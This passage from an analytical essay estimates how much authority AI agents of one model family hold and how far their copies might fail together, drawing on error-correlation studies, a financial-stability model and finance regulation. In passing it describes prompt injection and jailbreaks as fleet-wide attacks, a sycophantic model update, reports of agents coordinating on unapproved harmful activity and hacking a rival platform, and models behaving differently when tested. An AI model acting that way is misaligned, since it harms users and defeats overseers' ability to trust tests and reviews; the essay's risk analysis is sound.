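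Counting purchases that AI influenced as purchases that agents made would cause a bigger error than any of these. The State of AI Report also cites Salesforce's estimate that AI influenced $262 billion of the $1.29 trillion in holiday sales, which includes cases where a model helped someone choose and the person then paid. Using that fraction, about 20%, as the agents' share would make the result about 100 times as large as using 0.2%. EMARKETER's *FAQ on agentic commerce* includes a forecast that AI platforms would account for 1.5% of American online retail sales in 2026. Lichtenberg quotes Ndidi Oteh, who runs the consulting firm Accenture's marketing business, as saying that agents made less than 1% of American purchases over Black Friday and Cyber Monday. The two figures may not conflict, since the forecast covers a full year and may include sales through AI platforms that agents didn't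 complete.

### Why the check stops at consumer spending

Even a perfect version of this check would set a limit on only one part of the total, the money that consumers' agents spend. Retail sales figures leave out most invoices that companies pay each other, and businesses hold 83% of the money in the invented example. The sales figures also leave out an agent's ability to read a mailbox or unlock a door.

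Sales figures don't put an upper limit on agents' standing authority over consumers' money, because an unspent cap generates no sales. An analyst would have to estimate the total caps by dividing spending by the fraction of the caps that agents use. Suppose a model family's consumers spend $0.59 billion a month through agents. If the agents use 20% of the caps, the caps total about $3 billion, but if they use 1%, the caps total $59 billion. Only the developer's or deployers' records can show which is closer.

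### Reporting a range for each account

Reporting only "$10.6 billion" would mislead because the possible errors in the example are large. For a low estimate, the analyst can subtract $0.2 billion each for duplicate budgets, expired cards and sampling error (about twice the typical sampling error), which gives $10.0 billion. For a high estimate, the analyst can add $0.2 billion for sampling error, $1.0 billion for uncapped accounts and $1.2 billion for products with an unnamed model, which gives $13.0 billion. This range is cautious because the errors are unlikely to all go the same way.

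A report for the family might then look like this. The figures for permissions and actuators are also invented.

| Account | What it counts | Standing | Unattended | Exercised in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Dollars per month | $10.0–13.0 billion | $4.0–6.5 billion | $0.53–0.59 billion |
| Permissions, direct | Mailboxes from which agents may send | 5.8–6.6 million | 1.1–1.4 million | 2.3–2.5 million |
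| Permissions, reachable | Bank accounts that agents could enter by resetting a password | 0.4–3.0 million | 0.4–3.0 million | None recorded |
| Actuators | Door locks that agents may open | 0.9–1.1 million | 180,000–220,000 | 300,000–320,000 |

The high figure for unattended money assumes that no uncapped or unnamed account needs approval. The range for exercised money is narrow because the analyst can check it against actual payments, and the only uncertainty is whether to include the unnamed products. The range for bank accounts is wide because few people have checked which banks accept an emailed link alone.

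The table also needs a date, a list of the products it covers, an estimate of how many accounts could not have been selected, and the share of the money that the largest accounts hold. Nearly half the money is in 100,000 accounts, and without that last figure a reader might picture 20 million people with $530 each.

The rows should stay separate, because combining them into a single index would require putting a dollar value on a lock or a mailbox. The index would also have a single margin of error, so uncertainty about bank accounts could easily hide a real change in the number of locks.

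## Judging how far the copies would fail together

The $10.6 billion in the invented example is a guide to risk only to the extent that the agents can fail together. The usual measure is the pairwise correlation, ρ, which is 0 when two agents' failures are unrelated and 1 when they always fail together.

### A small correlation among a million agents

Suppose N agents each have a chance p of failing on a given day. Let Xᵢ be 1 if agent i fails that day and 0 if it doesn't. The number of failures is the sum of the Xᵢ, and it averages Np whatever the correlation. The correlation affects how far the number strays from that average, which statisticians measure with the variance:

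1. Each Xᵢ has a variance of p(1 − p).
2. Any two agents' failures have a covariance, which measures how far they vary together, of ρp(1 − p).
3. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. N agents form N(N − 1) ordered pairs.

The variance of the number of failures is therefore:

Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If each of a million agents has a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day, an average of 1,000 fail per day. If ρ is 0, the variance is 999 and the standard deviation, its square root, is about 32, so almost every day has between 900 and 1,100 failures. If ρ is 0.01, the expression in square brackets is about 10,000 and the standard deviation rises to about 3,160. A million divided by 10,000 is 100, so the share of agents that fail varies from day to day as much as it would with only 100 independent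 agents.

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in any one pair. When one agent fails, the chance that a given other agent also fails that day rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, so the other is still nearly always fine. But a million agents form about 500 billion pairs, and the small covariances add up.

The same calculation works for money. If each failing agent loses its whole cap and ρ is above zero, the standard deviation of the loss in a large population is close to the total of the caps multiplied by √(p(1 − p)ρ). Doubling the number of equal grants doubles this standard deviation, compared with a 41% increase if failures are independent. For the family with $10.6 billion in caps, a daily p of 0.001 gives a standard deviation of about $34 million if ρ is 0.01 and less than $1 million if ρ is 0.

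### One correlation, three different worst days

The correlation between failures (ρ) doesn't determine how bad the worst day could be. In all three invented patterns below, a million agents average 1,000 failures a day and ρ is about 0.01.

| Pattern | Failures on an ordinary day | Failures on a bad day | Frequency of bad days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 groups of 10,000 agents, each of which fails as a unit | 0 | 10,000 or more | About 1 in 10 |
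| An occasional fault that makes a tenth of the agents fail | About 900 | 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| A very rare fault that makes every agent fail | About 990 | 1,000,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |

A developer with daily failure counts can estimate ρ by solving the formula for ρ. Suppose a million agents together average 1,000 failures a day, with a standard deviation of 320. The variance is then about 102 times what independent failures would produce, which gives a ρ of about 0.0001. Some of the extra variance may come from ordinary causes, such as heavier use on weekdays, so the developer should compare similar days.

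This method works well for the pattern with groups of 10,000, because a few months of records would contain several bad days. It fails for the very rare fault, because three years of records have about a 99% chance of containing no bad day, and the developer would then conclude that ρ is close to zero. Rare joint failures need a separate estimate based on their possible causes.

### What the error studies measure

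Most of the direct evidence on correlation comes from giving models the same questions. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten agents bet on the answers to two-choice questions from a test of common misconceptions. All ten ran on the same small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so by the formula above the ten carried about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more agents hardly helped, as the effective number stayed below 1.5 with anywhere from 5 to 40 agents.

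In separate runs with four model families, the correlation averaged 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity between copies to preference optimisation, a training stage that pushes a model towards answers people prefer. In one 8-billion-parameter model, that stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

Putting 0.68 straight into the formula for a million shopping agents would be a mistake, because the agents in the experiment all faced the same question at the same time, and some questions were harder than others. On an ordinary day, one household's agent is buying detergent while another's is moving a dentist's appointment. Suppose two randomly chosen agents face the same problem only 1% of the time and otherwise fail independently. The average correlation would then be about 0.0068, and the failure rate of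 a million agents would still vary as much as that of about 147 independent ones. The experiment also used small models and questions that probably lead to shared mistakes, so the correlation for current models doing ordinary errands could be much lower.

Models from different developers also tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Having the same developer added only two to seven percentage points to the agreement rate. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

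Later studies support this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company.

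These results suggest that model family is a poor guide to which models will share ordinary errors. Tieman and Markou (2026) argue in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* that the number of developers or families is also a poor predictor of whether models will fail together. They propose testing how well a compression program can shorten two models' responses when it compresses them together. If one response helps to compress the other, the two probably have a similar structure. Across 38 models and ten sets of benchmark questions, pairs with less similar responses shared fewer wrong answers, though the relationship was modest. In majority votes, groups of five models chosen with this test gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

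The family is still a sensible boundary for other failures, such as those caused by a faulty update, because an update to one developer's weights doesn't change another's. But two developers' models may make the same mistake about Colombian law. An analyst could reasonably use the family total for faulty updates and warn that some errors will affect more than one family.

Shared errors also weaken checks that use one model to supervise another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when one model writes, defends and tests the same software, its checks may miss the weaknesses it left in the code. The paper describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a majority vote of five improved reliability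 less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. An AI reviewer that approves an agent's requests in place of the user may therefore miss many of the bad ones, particularly if it runs on the same model as the agent.

People don't fail independently either. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers separately wrote software to the same specification, and their programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Programmers with similar training can misread a specification in the same way. The fair comparison for a population of agents is with the people who would otherwise do the work, whose failures are weakly correlated.

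### A model of shared shocks

A correlation measures how closely failures go together but not how much harm they do. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) try to connect the two. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but they write in a personal capacity and call the monograph preliminary.

They begin with a single agent and adapt a formula that banks use for loans, in which the expected loss is the chance of default times the share of the loan lost times the amount owed. For an agent, the expected harm is roughly the product of three factors:

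- **Probability of a harmful action.** If each of T steps has a chance h of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ.
- **Severity.** This is the size of the harm times the fraction that nobody can undo. The fraction that people can undo is the chance of noticing in time multiplied by the chance of then repairing the damage.
- **Blast radius.** This is how much the action can reach, such as the number of accounts.

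Suppose a shopping task takes 12 steps, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a wrong $40 payment. The chance of at least one wrong payment is about 1.2%. If the user notices 90% of wrong payments in time and gets refunds for half of those, the average loss is 55% of the payment, or $22 per mistake. The expected harm per task is about 26 cents if the mistake affects one account, and about $263 if the same mistake would repeat across 1,000 accounts.

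Multiplying averages in this way assumes that the three factors are unrelated, but an attacker can raise all three at once by making a harmful action more likely, hiding it from monitoring and opening up more accounts. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 tasks, with attacks 3% of the time. The average loss was $1,775, but multiplying the separate averages gave $838. Attacks occurred in 98% of the worst 1% of tasks.

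Nagaraj and Lee split the loss of each agent in a fleet, meaning many agents built on one model, into a private part and a part from a shock that hits all the agents at once. In their main example, the shock occurs in 3% of periods and adds one unit to each agent's loss, while private losses average 0.15 units. They measure risk by the average loss per agent in the worst 5% of periods. In a very large fleet, private losses average out to 0.15 units per agent in every period. The worst 5% of periods include all of the 3% with a shock, so the shock adds an average of 0.6 units across them and raises the measured risk from 0.15 to 0.75.

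Adding more agents never lowers the loss of 0.75 per agent. This is what Nagaraj and Lee mean by a common exposure that a larger fleet does not dilute. The fleet's total loss in those periods therefore grows in proportion to its size.

The result is correct, but it follows almost directly from the assumption that the shock reaches every agent. A shock that reached only half of them would add 0.3 instead of 0.6. The mathematics can't show whether real models face such shocks, how often, or what share of the copies a shock would hit.

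In contagion, by contrast, the trouble starts with one agent and spreads through links such as shared passwords or tools. Nagaraj and Lee use a random network in which the important number is the branching ratio, β, the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises. The threshold for a large outbreak is a β of 1. If each agent has links to ten others and an 8% chance of compromising each one, β is 0.8, and an outbreak dies out after a few agents however large the fleet is. At 12%, β is 1.2, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 31% of the fleet. At a β of 2, it reaches about 80%. The share S that a large outbreak reaches is the positive solution of S = 1 − e^(−βS).

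Splitting the fleet into 16 equal groups with no links between them would cut the 80% to 5% if the outbreak starts in only one group. An attacker who can start an outbreak in every group would still reach the full 80%.

Agents that can message each other have a second kind of link, because one agent may persuade another to do harm with its own legitimate permissions. If shared tools contribute 0.8 to β and messages contribute 0.4, the total of 1.2 is above the threshold, and a firm that checked only the tools would wrongly conclude that its fleet was safe. Adding the two numbers assumes that an agent misled by a message can then affect others through both tools and messages. If it can only pass on the message, neither channel is above the threshold and the outbreak dies out.

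Household assistants with separate accounts probably have few links to one another, so common shocks matter more for them than contagion. Contagion matters more inside a company where hundreds of agents write to the same code or read the same documents.

Nagaraj and Lee also show that losses can rise together among agents that run on entirely different models, if the agents copy one another more when conditions are bad. A total for one model family would miss this. But Nagaraj and Lee call the increased copying a conjecture, and the early evidence is mixed. They describe a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which AI agents followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the financial professionals in an earlier version. However, agents instructed to maximise profit did start copying others when copying was profitable.

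Nagaraj and Lee chose all the numbers in the monograph to illustrate how the model behaves and did not estimate them from real deployments. They regard estimation as the main unsolved problem, because a fleet's whole history may contain one fleet-wide failure or none. Their strongest claim, that only prevention reduces irreversible harm, assumes that reviewers can't stop an irreversible action before it happens. They concede that the claim weakens if reviewers catch some of these actions in time. The monograph is therefore more useful as a list of what to measure than as a forecast.

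### Five causes and the totals they put at risk

A shock that hits many copies of a model could have any of the five causes below. Each cause reaches a different group of copies and puts a different total at risk, so a single figure for "the amount that could go wrong" would be misleading.

| Cause | Copies it reaches | Total to use |
|---|---|---|
| Outage or withdrawal | Those that use the affected service or version | Exercised authority |
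| Faulty update | Those that run the new version | Unattended authority |
| Attack that works on every copy | Those that the attacker can get a message or file to | Unattended authority and whatever the agents can reach with it |
| Misuse by whoever controls the model | Those that the controller runs or instructs | Standing authority, less what outsiders can block |
| The model pursuing aims of its own | The whole family, including copies that others host | Everything the agents can reach |

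An outage stops agents from acting, so the harm is the work that doesn't get done. Exercised authority is the right total here because unused grants do no work. A household whose shopping agent goes down still has its $100 and can go to the shop, but a company that no longer has staff who know how to pay its invoices is in more trouble. The harm depends on how long the outage lasts and how quickly people can take over or switch to another model. An outage at a data centre could also stop models from several families at once, so the analyst should group copies by host as well as by family.

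The copies can also fail together for non-technical reasons. On June 12, 2026, the United States Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Careful testing of the models' behaviour would not have revealed this risk, because the models didn't malfunction. Products that used them had a way to keep working only if they could switch to an older Claude model or another developer's model. An estimate of an outage's effects should therefore record which deployers have a tested substitute.

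A faulty update leaves the agents running but makes them behave worse. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that automated tests and small user trials had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. The company began to reverse the update on April 28.

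The update mostly affected conversations, since few people had given ChatGPT much authority at the time. An equally subtle fault in a shopping agent could be expensive within three days, because an agent with a $100 monthly cap can spend it all in an afternoon. If a bad update reached 20 million such agents and made a tenth of them waste the full $100, the loss would be $200 million. If the developer had first released the update to 1% of accounts and found the fault there, the loss would have been $2 million. A developer's release schedule may therefore affect the loss on the worst day more than the correlation between its agents does.

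Unattended authority is the right total to use for updates only if people refuse the bad requests they see. A flattering model might be unusually good at getting bad requests approved, and the loss could then approach the standing total.

An attack that works on every copy exploits something they share. One method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. Nagaraj and Lee include universal prompt injections among their common shocks, along with bad updates and jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its restrictions. They also point out that a widely used model is an attractive target. The attacker may need to find the weakness only once, but the possible gain grows with every additional agent.

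Hansen and Lee's experiment suggests how an attacker could exploit a shared quirk. When they reversed the usual colours, so that red meant good news and green meant bad, about a quarter of the agents' decisions became outright errors, such as buying on bad news, even though the agents still had the correct probabilities. This was a laboratory experiment with no real attacker, but it shows that a change in presentation alone can mislead many agents in the same way.

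An attacker still has to get the message to the agents. A poisoned page on a recipe site reaches only the agents that visit it, while an email can reach anyone whose address the attacker has. If the attacker reaches a million of the 20 million agents and the attack works on 60% of that million, it affects 600,000 accounts. The total for those accounts should include indirect effects, such as getting into a bank account through a password reset, because an attacker will look for them, whereas ordinary errors rarely cause them.

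The developer, an employee, a government pressuring the developer, or an intruder could misuse control of the model. The people using the agents may see nothing wrong, because the agents are following instructions. OpenAI's repair of GPT-4o suggests how quickly a controller can reach every copy. Before restoring the old version, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. It did this to protect users, but someone could send a harmful instruction to every copy in the same way.

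The relevant total depends on who enforces the limits. If the approval screen is part of the developer's own app, the developer can remove it, so it offers little protection against misuse by the developer. A limit that a bank or card network enforces would still apply. Someone who steals a copy of the weights gets the model's capability but none of the authority that users delegated to it, because the weights contain no one's passwords or card numbers.

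The last cause is a tendency, left by training, to pursue aims that neither the model's developer nor its users want. Since the copies share their weights, they may well share this tendency. According to Tieman and Markou, in a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, hundreds of agents coordinated on harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused. Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself, which may be the same incident.

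Neither description shows that the agents had aims of their own. They may have been pursuing an assigned task by means nobody wanted. Either way, the low number of refusals matters because it means the other agents did little to stop the activity. A population of similar agents can't be relied on to restrain a few that go wrong.

The total should be widest for this cause, because the developer can't switch off any copies on other firms' computers that have the same tendency, and an agent pursuing an outcome may persuade people to approve actions it can't take alone. Its probability is also the hardest to estimate. Nagaraj and Lee warn that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. If it does, even a million good test results would be weak evidence of what the copies would do when a real opportunity arose.

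### Different prompts, tools and permissions

One might object that the copies in use differ too much to be expected to fail together. A bookkeeper's agent and a teenager's shopping assistant may use the same weights but have different instructions, tools and limits. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that models are sensitive to even small changes in the wording of a prompt.

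The objection has some force for ordinary errors. Begin and colleagues gave ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, and the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 without a loss of accuracy. In a large population, this drop would cut the standard deviation of the number of failures by only about 14%, because the standard deviation is proportional to the square root of the correlation. Making the models' answers more random also lowered the correlation, but too much randomness made the answers worse.

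Those agents still faced identical questions. Real users' tasks differ far more than the roles in the experiment did, and this variety probably does more than different prompts to stop agents from making the same ordinary errors at the same time. The variety disappears when many agents face the same problem, such as a change to a popular shop's checkout page or a false news story about a bank. The agents' setups may also vary less than they appear to. Twenty million users of one product have different shopping lists, but their agents share most of the developer's instructions, tools and software.

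The objection doesn't hold for outages. If the servers are down or the developer has to withdraw the model, every agent stops, however good its prompt. For an outage that affects the whole service, the correlation between the agents' failures is 1 by definition.

Shared exploits fall in between. A particular wording may fail against some prompts, but an attacker can try many wordings and doesn't need to succeed every time. Differences in tools help more, since an agent that can't read email is safe from an attack that arrives by email. Differences in permissions limit the damage from an attack but don't affect whether it succeeds. A hijacked grocery agent with a firm $100 cap can spend only $100. The total already includes that cap, so lowering ρ because of it would count the same protection twice.

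A developer could settle much of the argument by recreating a random sample of its customers' setups, including their prompts, tools and approval rules, with fake money and accounts. It could then run the same attack or faulty update on all of them and weight each failure by how much authority the setup has been granted. Suppose an attack succeeds on 30% of the setups, but those setups hold 70% of the unattended money. The figure to use for that attack is 70%, which is higher than 30% because the agents with more authority were easier to hijack in this example.

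## How finance adds up power held on behalf of others

Financial regulators faced a similar counting problem decades ago. When millions of savers each give the same manager some money to invest, none of them can see how much the manager controls in total, and one bad decision can affect all their accounts. Regulators now add up such accounts in several ways, which differ in what they count and who they consider to hold it.

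### Holdings: Form 13F

In finance, investment discretion is the authority to decide what an account buys and sells. As the law firm HSF Kramer (2020) explains, an American manager must file Form 13F with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if it has discretion over at least $100 million of certain securities, mostly listed shares, on the last trading day of any month in the year. A manager with discretion over the accounts of 2,000 clients, each holding $60,000 of listed shares, has discretion over $120 million in total, so it must file even though each client owns far less than $100 million. It lists its holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter, and the public can read the list, except for any holdings the SEC agrees to keep confidential.

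Congress created the Form 13F reporting requirement in 1975 to show regulators and the public what large institutions held and how they might affect the market. The $100 million threshold initially captured 75% of the value of institutions' shareholdings, according to IR Impact's *Issuers and investors express concerns about SEC’s proposed 13F rule change* (2020). Because the market had grown so much, the SEC's *Reporting Threshold for Institutional Investment Managers* (2020) proposed raising the threshold to $3.5 billion. This would have exempted about 89% of filers while still covering more than 90% of the money. Many companies and investors objected, and the SEC never adopted the change. In September 2025 it asked to keep using the form with the same $100 million threshold, according to PRIA's *SEC Modernizes Form 13F for Billion-Dollar Stock Portfolio Disclosures* (2025).

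Managers' holdings are therefore about as uneven as the caps in the invented example, where half a percent of the accounts held nearly half the money. A high threshold could exempt most deployers from reporting without losing much of the total.

The form also guards against double counting. If two managers have joint discretion over the same shares, one reports them and names the other. A budget identifier would similarly stop an analyst from counting one $100 cap twice. A separate column shows who may vote the shares, because a manager can decide what to buy without deciding how to vote.

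The form covers only a narrow range of assets, so a manager with $100 billion in government bonds and no listed shares files nothing. It also identifies the manager but not whatever helped the manager decide. If ten managers let the same AI model choose their shares, they would file ten separate forms, and nobody could add up the holdings by model.

### Trading: the large trader rule

Form 13F resembles a count of standing authority because it shows what a manager controls on a given day. The SEC's large trader rule is closer to a count of exercised authority. *Large Trader Reporting* (2011) applies the rule to anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million of American exchange-listed securities in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month. The broker Charles Schwab was still telling customers the same thresholds applied in August 2026.

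Mondaq's *SEC Release Adopts New Rule 13h-1 and Form 13H Large Trader Reporting* explains that the rule covers all the accounts over which someone has discretion, including through people they control. The rule adds sales to purchases, so a manager who buys $12 million of shares for some clients and sells $9 million for others on the same day has traded $21 million and must register.

A large trader registers by filing Form 13H, normally within 10 days, and files it again every year. According to Firstrade's *Large Trader Reporting Requirement*, the SEC keeps the form confidential and gives the trader a 13-character identification number. The trader gives this number to every broker it uses and says which accounts it covers. Brokers keep records of the trades under that number and hand them over when the SEC asks. The SEC wanted to identify the largest traders and get their trading records,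 which it needs to reconstruct a sudden fall in the market.

The number is probably the most useful part of the rule for anyone counting AI agents, because it connects accounts at unrelated brokers without requiring the brokers to share customer lists. An identifier for the model family, attached to each agent payment, could connect purchases made through unrelated banks in the same way. Unlike a trader's number, it would have to change whenever a product switched models.

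### Positions: the CFTC's aggregation rules

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as wheat, at a set price on a later date. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how many contracts one trader may hold in some commodities, because a trader with a large enough position could distort the price as the delivery date approaches. A trader could get around the limit by splitting a position among several accounts, so the CFTC has rules about which accounts to add together.

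Unless an exemption applies, a trader must count:

- positions in any account whose trading the trader controls
- positions in any account in which the trader owns a stake of 10% or more
- positions of anyone with whom the trader has an express or implied agreement to act together.

Suppose the limit for a commodity is 1,000 contracts. A trader who holds 400, controls 350 for a client and owns 15% of a company that holds 300 is treated as holding all 1,050, which is over the limit. Each commodity has its own limit, and traders must stay below it at all times rather than report a total once a quarter. Brokers send the CFTC daily reports on large positions.

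The exemptions depend largely on who makes the decisions. Akin Gump's *CFTC Adopts Amendments to Position Limit Aggregation Rules* describes an exemption for client accounts run by an independent account controller. A qualifying firm can leave those accounts out of its own total, except for contracts close to physical delivery. If separate decision-makers justify separate totals, then the fact that many users share one model is a reason to add together the authority they delegate to it.

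The CFTC's 2016 rules come even closer to this idea by separately covering substantially identical trading. Someone who controls several accounts that follow nearly the same strategy has to add them together, even if an exemption would otherwise apply. But the requirement still depends on one person controlling the accounts. Two strangers whose agents run on the same model have no agreement, and neither controls the other's account, so the CFTC would count their accounts separately however similarly the agents traded.

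Similarity also seems hard to use as a legal test. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Extends No Action Relief on Certain Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025) reports that in 2025 CFTC staff granted industry groups' request to extend temporary relief from several parts of the aggregation rules, including the part on identical strategies.

### Damage from a failure: the bank score

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of regulators from around the world, scores large banks by how much their failure could harm the global economy. Its *Global systemically important banks* divides the score into five categories, each worth 20%.

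| Category | Indicators, in euros |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities outside the home country |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms, debts to them, securities outstanding |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients, payments, underwriting, trading volume |
| Complexity | Derivatives traded off exchanges, hard-to-value assets, securities held for trading or sale |

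For each indicator, the Committee divides a bank's amount by the total for all the banks in its sample and multiplies by 10,000, so a bank with 3% of the total gets 300 points. It averages the indicators in each category, counting underwriting and trading volume half as much as the other two indicators in their category, and then averages the five categories. A bank with at least 130 points normally goes on the list of systemically important banks and must hold extra capital. Regulators can also use their judgement to add a bank.

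The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, publishes a list of global systemically important banks each November, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). The sample behind the list includes the 75 largest banks, any others on the previous year's list and some that national regulators add, all of which report every year. The list for 2026 has 29 banks, and JPMorgan Chase is the only one in the highest group in use, according to Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026). Banks in that group must hold extra capital worth 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets.

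The score is designed to measure the impact of a failure, not its likelihood. A standing total for an AI model is similar, because $10.6 billion in caps is the same amount whether or not the model is reliable.

The Committee also counts property that a bank looks after for clients but doesn't own, because those clients might struggle to find another firm to do the same work if the bank failed. At the end of 2024, the banks in the sample held about €228 trillion for clients, according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. A bank with a tenth of that would get 67 points from this indicator alone, just over half of what it needs to be listed.

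The same method could produce a single score for an AI model, since dividing by a total removes the units. The analyst would still have to choose how much weight to give control over door locks relative to control over money.

In 2013 the Committee found that the substitutability category affected banks with a dominant role in payments or custody more than it had intended, so it capped the category at 500 points, which limits its contribution to the final score to 100 points. A bank that handled every payment in the sample and held every client's assets would still need 30 points from other categories to reach 130. An AI score with the same cap could miss a model that made nearly all agent payments and did little else.

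Scores based on shares also can't show growth in the total. The sample's total exposures rose from €66 trillion in 2013 to €112 trillion in 2024, but a bank that grew at the same rate would have kept the same size score. If every model family's grants grew tenfold, their scores wouldn't change either.

### The dispute over asset managers

It is still debatable whether the total assets a firm manages for clients show anything about the danger the firm poses. American regulators faced this question after the 2008 financial crisis, when the Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Council can "designate" a nonbank financial firm, which puts it under Federal Reserve supervision, if the firm's distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability.

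The Council asked the Treasury's Office of Financial Research to study asset managers. The office's *Asset Management and Financial Stability* (2013) estimated that the American industry managed about $53 trillion. It described several ways trouble could spread. Managers might crowd into the same investments and then all try to sell. Savers might rush to withdraw from a fund, forcing it to sell quickly at low prices. Borrowing could enlarge the losses, and problems at one large firm could cause clients to leave its other funds. The office also acknowledged that it had little data on accounts managers run for individual large clients.

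BlackRock, Fidelity and other firms replied that managers are agents. The clients own the assets, and a separate custodian, usually a bank, holds them. Clients choose the strategy, receive the gains and bear the losses. If a manager fails, clients can move their accounts to another. On this view, it is a mistake to compare $4 trillion managed for clients with $4 trillion on a bank's balance sheet. A 10% fall in the value of the assets could make the bank insolvent, because it owes money to its depositors, while the manager would earn lower fees.

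This is a good answer to the worry that a manager might go bankrupt and take its clients' money with it, but a weaker answer to the worry about selling. If funds worth hundreds of billions of dollars all sell the same bonds in a week, the price falls no matter who owns them, and other holders lose money too. But critics of the 2013 report also said that it offered little evidence that managers' decisions cause this, and the SEC took the unusual step of inviting public comments on another agency's research.

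The industry mostly won. In July 2014 the Council told its staff to concentrate on the industry's products and activities instead of individual firms, and it has never designated an asset manager. In 2014 the FSB and the main international group of securities regulators proposed ways to identify systemically important funds. They did the same for managers in 2015, then put the work on hold that July. In 2017 the FSB instead issued 14 recommendations on activities, including some on funds that allow quick withdrawals but hold assets that are slow to sell.

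The Council has since changed its position on which approach should come first. Its 2019 guidance gave priority to activities, and its 2023 guidance removed that priority so that the Council could respond to a threat whatever its source. A proposal in the Federal Register (2026) would restore it. The Council would first look for risky products or practices across the whole market, asking what could trigger a problem, how it would spread, how it would affect the financial system and whether it could seriously damage the economy. It would then work with existing regulators on a response. The Council would consider designating a firm only if this approach didn't deal with the risk, and it would have to weigh the costs and benefits and assess how likely the firm was to get into trouble, a likelihood the Basel score leaves out.

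The Council voted unanimously for the proposal, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). The Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body, welcomed it in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026). The Council was still working on a final version in July, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026), an account of the Council's September meeting, mentions no vote on a final version.

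The Council has not designated a firm in more than a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (2026) found that the committee responsible for designations hadn't met in the five years it examined, although the committee's charter requires quarterly meetings. The inspectors general were told that nobody had selected a company to consider.

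Looking at activities still requires totals, but each total covers one activity across many firms, such as all the funds that let investors withdraw daily while holding assets that are slow to sell. For AI, this would mean counting every agent that could reset a bank password, whichever model it runs on.

### Where the agency reply fits an AI model

The reply works well if a developer goes bankrupt. The woman with the grocery budget would still have her $100, and the developer's creditors would have no claim to it. Her cap also resembles a client's instructions to a manager.

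The comparison with fund managers works less well for a fault shared by every copy of a model. A large manager's funds usually have different staff and strategies, whereas copies of a model have the same weights. BlackRock's risk software, Aladdin, is a closer comparison than its funds, because other managers use it to manage money that BlackRock doesn't control.

The reply also relies on a custodian. A bank or card network can fill that role for money by refusing payments above the cap. Nobody does this for a mailbox, where the email provider will usually carry out whatever a signed-in agent requests. Unlike a manager, a model is also not a legal person with duties to its clients, so responsibility is split among the developer, deployer and principal.

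Household agents are less worrying than funds in one respect, because 20 million bad grocery orders mostly hurt the people who placed them, while a mass sale of bonds hurts people who never hired the fund manager.

### Proxy advisers

Proxy advisers recommend how shareholders should vote on matters such as directors and executive pay. A fund with shares in thousands of companies can't easily study every vote, so it may buy recommendations from ISS or Glass Lewis, the two dominant firms. The fund keeps the right to vote, but it can have the adviser's system fill in and submit its ballots unless somebody intervenes. The adviser then has something close to the authority to vote for the fund without supervision.

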